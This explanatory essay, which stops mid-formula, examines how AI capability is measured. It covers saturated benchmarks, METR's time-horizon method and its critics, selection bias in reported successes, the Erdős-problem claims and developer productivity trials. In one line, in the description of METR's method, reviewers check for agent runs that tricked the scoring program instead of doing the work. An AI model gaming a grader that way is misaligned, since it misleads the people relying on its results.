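The top three models on Vals AI's list scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%, or 485, 482 and 481 tasks out of 500. At that level, the standard error from using only 500 tasks is about 0.8 points, as large as the gap between first and third. The benchmark is saturated: the best systems score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models.

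A saturated test still gives a lower bound on ability. A model that solves nearly every task can do at least this kind of task, provided it hasn't memorized the answers. But the test gives no upper bound, because a model that can only just manage these fixes and one that could rewrite Django from scratch would get almost the same score. Showing that AI can't yet do something requires a test that it still fails.

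Such tests are expensive. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. Comparing models with people costs even more. If two specialists each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours each, their 3,200 hours of work could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. As recently as 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost about $100,000.

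Writing benchmark tasks also takes time, and a test may be nearly saturated before it is finished. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a version of Cognition's benchmark that Cognition has already replaced with version 2.0. Large tasks are easier to mark when they have an obvious standard of correctness. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code, and the original program determines what the copy should do. This method can test long projects, but only those where somebody has already decided what to build.

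### Does the test measure what people say it measures?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair small, well-described faults in popular Python projects, but people treat it as a measure of software engineering. A model could be excellent at these repairs and still be poor at much of the rest of the job.

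Many benchmarks have a gap of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. The review gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems use easy numbers because contestants can't use calculators. A high score on AIME questions therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

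The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A missing justification doesn't make a benchmark invalid. But neither a failure nor a success on a poorly justified test proves whether models can reason.

Validity matters even more for claims about the speed of progress, because the abilities that are easiest to test may be improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: a general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. Models trained to reason at length before answering improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results.

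The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although programs can check its answers too. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for those conditions. Easy checking may therefore speed up progress only on the kinds of tasks that developers also target, though the data for WeirdML are thin. None of the four measures isolates work that is hard to check, so the study gives a reason to expect slower progress on such work but doesn't measure it.

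*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Writing for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues nevertheless conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

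### What one can say on the basis of a score

A score is easier to interpret if its publisher also says what is wrong with the test. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset. The cleaner subset for SWE-bench Verified could be the 418 or so tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty.

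Differences between scores are hard to interpret even on a flawless test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every extra point represents the same amount. Going from 40% to 50% may take a small improvement or a huge one, depending on which tasks the test happens to include. A benchmark can therefore show which of two models is better at something without showing how much better, and a flattening of scores doesn't by itself mean that progress is slowing.

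*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), one of the newest benchmarks, tested seven models on 100 change requests that working engineers had written for 87 open-source projects. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The scoring includes checks for problems that would make a maintainer reject the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

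Given a short request, the best of these agents earn about two thirds of the available credit on changes more than 30 times as long as a typical SWE-bench Verified fix. The scoring gives partial credit, so they don't necessarily complete two thirds of the tasks. The score certainly doesn't show that they can do two thirds of a programmer's job.

On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its attempts. This is good evidence for the skeptic's view that the agents are still unreliable on hard changes. It doesn't show that they fail at 80% of programming, because Pigott chose tasks that were difficult for current models. It also doesn't show that people would do better. The reference solutions score 100% because Pigott calibrated the tests on them, and METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted.

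## What does a time horizon measure?

A score of 67.3% on ExpertCrowd-SWE means little unless you know how hard the tasks are. METR tries to get around this by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's graph of rising horizons became one of the most widely shared pictures of AI progress. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described the graph as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will matter a great deal.

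A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete by how long they would take a person, though people often take it to mean how long the agent can work by itself. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about even odds on a task that would take a person two hours, even if the agent needs only 20 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The lengths of separate tasks aren't added together, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

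### From human hours to a curve

METR's method has four steps.

1. It collects self-contained tasks with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. By early 2026 it had 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
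2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically gets about four attempts. METR drops the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finished in an hour and another in four hours counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's figure instead.
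3. It has the agent attempt every task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.
4. It fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

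where *t* is the human time for a task, here in minutes, and *p* is the probability that the model completes it. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 at 80%, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. METR estimates *α* and *β* for each model from its successes and failures. A higher *α* means better odds at every length, while *β* is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the log odds are zero, so the time horizon is

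*t*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*).

### Hours or seconds

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, gave METR's time horizons for the model as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Both numbers come from the same fitted curve, and together they determine it.

Going from 137 minutes to 25 takes log₂(137/25) ≈ 2.454 halvings. Over those halvings, the log odds of success rise from 0 to log 4 ≈ 1.386, so *β* ≈ 1.386/2.454 ≈ 0.565. At 99% success the odds are 99 to 1, and log 99 ≈ 4.595. Reaching 4.595 takes 4.595/0.565 ≈ 8.13 halvings, which gives a task length of 137/2^8.13 ≈ 0.49 minutes.

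| Success rate | Length of task on GPT-5's curve |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | half a minute |

In 2025, an enthusiast and a skeptic could cite the same curve, one to say that GPT-5 did two-hour programming jobs and the other to say that nobody should rely on it for anything longer than half a minute. Which number matters depends mostly on how hard the work is to check and how tolerable a failure would be.

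The half-minute figure, however, is an extrapolation beyond the data. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks than METR has, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. METR (2026) explained in January that if broken tasks kept every model's score below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Ord's rule, which assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, gives about two minutes at 99% when starting from the same 137 minutes, four times as long as the logistic curve gives. METR still expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

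GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. It had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would have helped only with those.

### The state of things in November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was so high because METR had few very long tasks for finding where the model starts to fail. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tried Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on its ability.

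METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is growth of about ten times a year. The doubling time in the 2025 paper was seven months, or about 3.3 times a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

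In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure is close to her first guess, but METR changed the tasks in between, so it doesn't show that the first guess was better.

We can roughly convert the 27-hour horizon to other success rates. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single *β* for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate *β* for each model, by 11 of their 12 measures. With GPT-5's *β*, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about five hours at 80% and six minutes at 99%. The 99% figure again goes well beyond the data, but the 99% horizon, which a skeptic could put at seconds in 2025, is probably now minutes.

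Longer horizons are harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. At the current pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 167 in less than ten months. But METR's tasks are self-contained, and most month-long human projects involve working with other people. METR asked in its January note what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI might be able to do a three-year project without supervision, or only with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, and the tests don't distinguish between the two.

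The 27-hour figure also applies only to work that a program can check. Models did much worse on the two November tests of judgment, which were designing AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful, while another summary calls some of them "borderline-useful". On either account, METR could not hand this part of its own work to a model.

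A likely reason is that developers can't easily train for such tasks, since it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. METR saw a similar weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. Two or three tasks are weak evidence for a claim about judgment in general. Kinniment and colleagues also report that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the evidence suggests a lag rather than a fixed limit.

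### Are the tasks too tidy?

Most objections to the graph start from the fact that real work is messier than METR's tasks, which METR accepts. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier half improved at a similar rate to the rest, with no sign of a plateau. They concede that their experiments could only detect large differences, and that progress might still be meaningfully slower on the mix of tasks that makes up a software engineer's job. METR also found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, which suggests that automatic scoring overstates the models' abilities.

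Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At 80% success, he puts METR-style horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on September 1, his METR-style estimate is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

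These ratios are probably too high. Naam inferred his METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's general capabilities index rather than from METR's tests. METR's own result for public models, published the day before his article, was 27 hours at 50% success. If that corresponds to about five hours at 80% success, the ratio to OpenAI's 12 minutes is about 25 instead of 133.

Impossible requests, an objection that Naam himself discusses, could explain some of what remains. METR made sure that a person had completed each task in its original set, but nobody does this for requests at work. If 15% of those requests were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. Even so, a large gap between test tasks and everyday work seems very likely. It would be easier to measure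 if more companies published such data. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Critics also complain that the graph covers only software and closely related work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It found broadly similar rates of growth, from very different starting points, on nine other benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, robotics and self-driving. A horizon of 27 hours on software tasks is therefore no reason to expect a horizon of 27 hours, or even 27 minutes, in another field.

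### Whose hours?

A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so it matters who did the work. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the project. When METR tried its method on a small set of its own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 2 hours 17 minutes might then take a maintainer between 8 and 27 minutes. METR replies that an agent also starts without background knowledge, and that readers should compare it with a new hire or a freelancer. That is a fair way to compare abilities, but a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent or to its own maintainer should use the maintainer's time.

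Measurements of how long people take are also scarce, especially for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the set in January, it acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

In late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much this uncertainty matters. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. Allowing for errors in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individual testers differ from one another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes could then be anything from one hour to a little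 over five.

The doubling time hardly changes because an error of this kind affects every model equally. If all the human times are 2.3 times too long, all the horizons are too, so the ratio between a new model's horizon and an old one's stays the same.

Some corrections make AI look better. In METR's largest original set of tasks, only 286 of 558 timed human attempts succeeded. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and counting them raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If it did, the harder tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows.

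### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR uses length as a stand-in for difficulty, but some long tasks are merely tedious. Nguyen and Fithian tested this stand-in by estimating the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then comparing it with the human time. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well, but tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

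Their correction mostly affects older models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. However, the relationship may not stay regular for tasks longer than those they studied, which took up to about 30 hours. It also doesn't hold in some other fields. They cite METR's own finding that the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success in understanding videos, and another study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

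*How to game the METR plot* argues, more basically, that the exponential trend largely follows from assuming a logistic curve. Accuracy on METR's main set of tasks alone predicts the horizons, so each steady gain in accuracy multiplies the horizon. A model's horizon could also lengthen considerably if it got a few of the longest tasks right, whether by luck or because its developer trained it for them.

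This correctly explains the steep upward curve, but not why growth has been so regular over time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the fit doesn't use release dates. If models had stopped getting better at the tasks, the same formula would have produced a flat line.

### Doubling what?

Lewis takes the objection about scales furthest. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 12. If equal additions to the horizon were equal additions to ability, those seven hours would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anybody believes. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts as an equal step, the dramatic curve becomes a roughly straight line. Lewis notes that Epoch AI's index already looks much like such a line, and he regards the two as essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis.

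Lewis thinks the statistical models can't supply the missing unit either. Epoch AI's index assumes a logistic relationship between ability and success, and that assumption determines which gaps in ability count as larger. Other curves can fit the data about as well and would give different gaps. Lewis adds that test designers keep choosing tasks that separate the current models, so changes in the tests can look like changes in AI. He suspects that the acceleration Epoch AI found in both its index and METR's horizons could partly come from a shared flaw, in which case the two measures don't independently confirm each other.

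If Lewis is right, the claims "AI ability is growing exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" have the same defect. Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale has this defect too, because it is also based on a logistic curve.

His argument still lets us rank models by time horizon, as we can by benchmark score. It also lets us make plain statements about tasks, because an hour of human work is a real unit, though not a unit of ability. "Opus 4.6 has about even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 12 hours" has a clear meaning, while "Opus 4.6 is more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5" does not. The 12-hour estimate could still be wrong, since its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

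## What can a single success, a single failure or a personal account prove?

METR bases each model's time horizon on nearly 1,400 attempts. Most people form their opinion of AI from far less evidence, such as a friend's story, a screenshot of a silly mistake or an afternoon with a coding agent.

One verified success refutes "AI cannot do this", and one failure refutes "AI always does this". Neither settles "AI usually does this", which is a claim about a rate. If Cherny's story about the memory fault is accurate, agents can find such faults, but it doesn't show whether they find one in two or one in fifty.

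A single success doesn't show how reliably a model can solve a problem, or how many other problems it failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, had GPT-6 Astra try some open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős several times each. It solved one of them in all six attempts and another in only one of three. Someone who saw one proof of each could not have told which problem the model solved more reliably. They also would not have known that all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed.

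### The missing denominator

If people give an agent a million tasks and it succeeds at 1% of them, they have ten thousand true success stories, enough to post a hundred a day for more than three months. An agent that succeeds at 99% of them would produce just as many true stories of failure. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) complains that in his field "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

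A likelihood ratio measures how much a story should change your mind. It is the probability of hearing the story if one hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if a rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying your earlier odds by this ratio gives your new odds.

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that an agent is good and succeeds at half of the tasks you care about, and an 80% chance that it is poor and succeeds at 1% of them. Your odds that it is good are 1 to 4. A colleague picks a task in advance and lets the agent try it once, and it succeeds. A good agent is 50 times as likely to succeed as a poor one (0.5/0.01), so your odds that it is good rise to 50 to 4, a probability of about 93%.

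Now suppose that you read the same story online, and that you would have seen it if any of a thousand users had succeeded. Somebody was almost certain to succeed whether the agent was good or poor. The likelihood ratio is about 1, and you should still think there is a 20% chance that the agent is good. If *n* independent attempts lie behind a story, and you would hear of at least one success if there were any, the ratio is

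(1 − 0.5^*n*) / (1 − 0.99^*n*).

| Attempts behind the story | Likelihood ratio | New probability that the agent is good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 93% |
| 10 | 10.4 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 20% |

Selection matters much less if the other hypothesis is that AI can't do the task at all. If that hypothesis is right, there should be no true success stories, however many people try. But a million attempts will produce some false reports of success, so how much a story proves depends on how well somebody has checked it.

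### Ten problems that GPT-5 did not solve

Thomas Bloom, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, runs a website that lists Erdős's problems and marks each as open or solved. In the fall of 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked GPT-5 about one marked as open, and the model pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to look for more such solutions.

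Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". In October, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called the post, which Weil has since deleted, "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems.

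The mistake came from the word "open". In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke explain that on Bloom's site it roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Weil had also claimed progress on 11 other problems, which appears to have consisted of partial results already in print for ten of them and a corrected misprint in the eleventh.

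Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that GPT-5 had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had supplied references, so it wasn't passing the solutions off as its own. Finding papers that a professional had looked for and missed is also useful. The ten results were good evidence that GPT-5 could search the mathematical literature, but almost no evidence about whether it could prove new theorems.

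### A report with its failures included

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran its mathematics agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) published the counts in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* and emphasized them on Tao's advice.

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered potentially correct | 212 |
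| Answers that mathematicians could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that also seemed to be new | 4 |

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers were worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often one that made it trivial. Of the other 13, nine were already in the literature. Aletheia had found the published solution to five of these and apparently rediscovered the other four. The last four answers were new, but two solved only part of a problem, and the team's experts thought that none deserved a research paper by itself.

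The team at one point had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell as they and outside experts found earlier solutions, and searching for these took more work than checking the proofs. A proof checker would not have helped, because it can't determine whether a theorem is new or whether it is the one Erdős had in mind. Even correctness was sometimes a matter of judgment. Four of the five mathematicians who marked the original answer to problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth thought one step was too loose. They never agreed, so the paper uses an answer from another run.

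Someone could quote these results as a success rate of 31.5% (63 of 200), 6.5% (13 of 200), 1.9% (13 of 700) or 0.6% (4 of 700). *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 of 700 is not a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia looked up, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The mathematicians also didn't grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker had filtered out, some of which could have been correct. Readers can see these problems only because the paper gives the numbers, which a headline such as "AI settles 13 open Erdős problems" would have left out.

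The counts describe one system during one week in December 2025. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that by October 2026, an internal OpenAI model had produced 372 families of results from about 4,000 attempted problems.

### The Illusion of Thinking

People can also read too much into a failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. They chose puzzles so that they could make each one harder without changing its rules.

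In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

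The team took 25 answers from each model at each size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which for the Tower of Hanoi was around eight disks. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working instead of more. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds". Communications of the ACM published a commentary titled *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*.

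Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied that the failures came from the design of the experiment. His paper, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, was written largely by Claude Opus. His best point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, so Apple had marked the models wrong for not solving impossible puzzles. Apple dropped those sizes from a revised version, but noted that the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

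Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of a puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty.

Lawsen's second point, that long solutions could exceed the amount of text a model can produce, doesn't explain the collapse. He estimates about ten tokens (short chunks of text) per move, so the solution for eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short, as some outputs indicated. But Apple found that the models typically made their first wrong move on eight disks after about 40 moves, which stopping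 early doesn't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The programs were nearly always correct, although he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. So the models could write the method as code but could not reliably carry it out step by step themselves.

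A model's accuracy can collapse on a long task even if its reasoning doesn't, because small errors compound. If a model had an independent 99% chance of getting each move in the Tower of Hanoi right, it would complete 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, but 255 moves only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that results on a similar version of the puzzle fit an accumulation of small random errors. Apple had objected that one model still collapsed when the team turned off the randomness in how it picks each token. This is evidence against that randomness as the source of the errors, but they could arise elsewhere in the model.

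By November 2025, a system that combined many language-model calls had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). But the weakness Apple found remains. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a different task with many dependent steps. Without tools, Sol's accuracy fell from 10 out of 10 on the shallowest problems to 3 out of 100 on much deeper ones. When the models could run code, they mostly succeeded even on the deep problems.

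Stated narrowly, Apple's main finding has therefore held up. Reasoning models working without tools make mistakes when they carry out long procedures. The finding was never good evidence that language models can't reason, or that systems built from them can't complete long tasks.

### Can programmers tell whether AI makes them faster?

Someone who uses AI every day can draw on hundreds of tasks, so their account has a broader basis than a single story. But a programmer who finishes a task with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

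METR tested such guesses in a randomized trial in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks from those projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden, and the tasks took two hours on average. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

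Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut their time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes on average when AI was allowed, but a programmer who thought AI had saved 20% would have guessed that the task would take almost 150 minutes without it. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

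The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with and without AI. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for taking less time.

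The trial is also only one case. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, and the programmers knew their large, mature projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might give substantial speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The result refutes the idea that experienced programmers can always tell whether AI is helping them, but it doesn't show that everyone who reports a speedup is wrong.

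### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time taken.

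METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would cut three of them to half an hour each and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 4.5 of the 20 hours, or 22.5%. If the programmer leaves those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

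Two other changes made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers now ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the new data as suggesting that recent models "cause material acceleration". The full account is more cautious. It describes a larger speedup than in early 2025 as likely, but the data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The 19% slowdown was measured with models from early 2025, so it doesn't establish the effect of today's AI. The second trial doesn't prove a speedup either, given its confidence intervals.

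METR still asks programmers for their own estimates. In May, METR (2026) described surveys as flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be impossible to study. In its survey, METR asks separately how much faster people work with AI and how much more value they produce. The two can differ, since someone may use the time saved on less valuable work.

### Questions to ask about any account

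Tao says that public evidence about AI in mathematics often leaves out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Similar omissions can mislead people about failures and about work outside mathematics.

| Question | How a success can mislead | How a failure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many tries were there? | Ninety-nine failed attempts may lie behind it. | A second attempt may succeed. |
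| Who chose the case? | The user may have picked their best result out of a year's work. | A critic may have searched for a question that the model gets wrong. |
| How much help did the model have? | A person may have supplied the main idea or repaired the result. | The model may have had no way to run code or look things up. |
| Who checked the result? | The answer may be correct but old, or may answer a different question. | The task may be impossible, or the marking may be wrong. |
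| Which model was it, and when? | The developer may not have released the model. | A newer model may already do the task. |

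## Is software engineering solved?

Pigott's benchmark covers the middle of a software engineer's job, turning a written request into a code change. Somebody first has to decide what to build and specify it, and afterward somebody has to test the code, review it, deploy it to users, maintain it for years and take responsibility when it fails. Agents do far more of some of these kinds of work than others.

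AI has gone furthest in writing code, and at the leading AI laboratories it now writes most of it. Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, which engineers then approved, up from 50% the previous fall (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) quotes Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, as saying that "coding is no longer the bottleneck." The share is lower elsewhere. In a survey that EconoTimes also cites, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025.

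### Why the share of code is a poor measure of the work

Suppose AI wrote every line. It would still have done only the part of the job that consists of writing lines. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, cite a 2019 review in which estimates of the time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61%. If coding takes a fraction *f* of the working week and AI makes it instant, the same people can produce

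1 / (1 − *f*)

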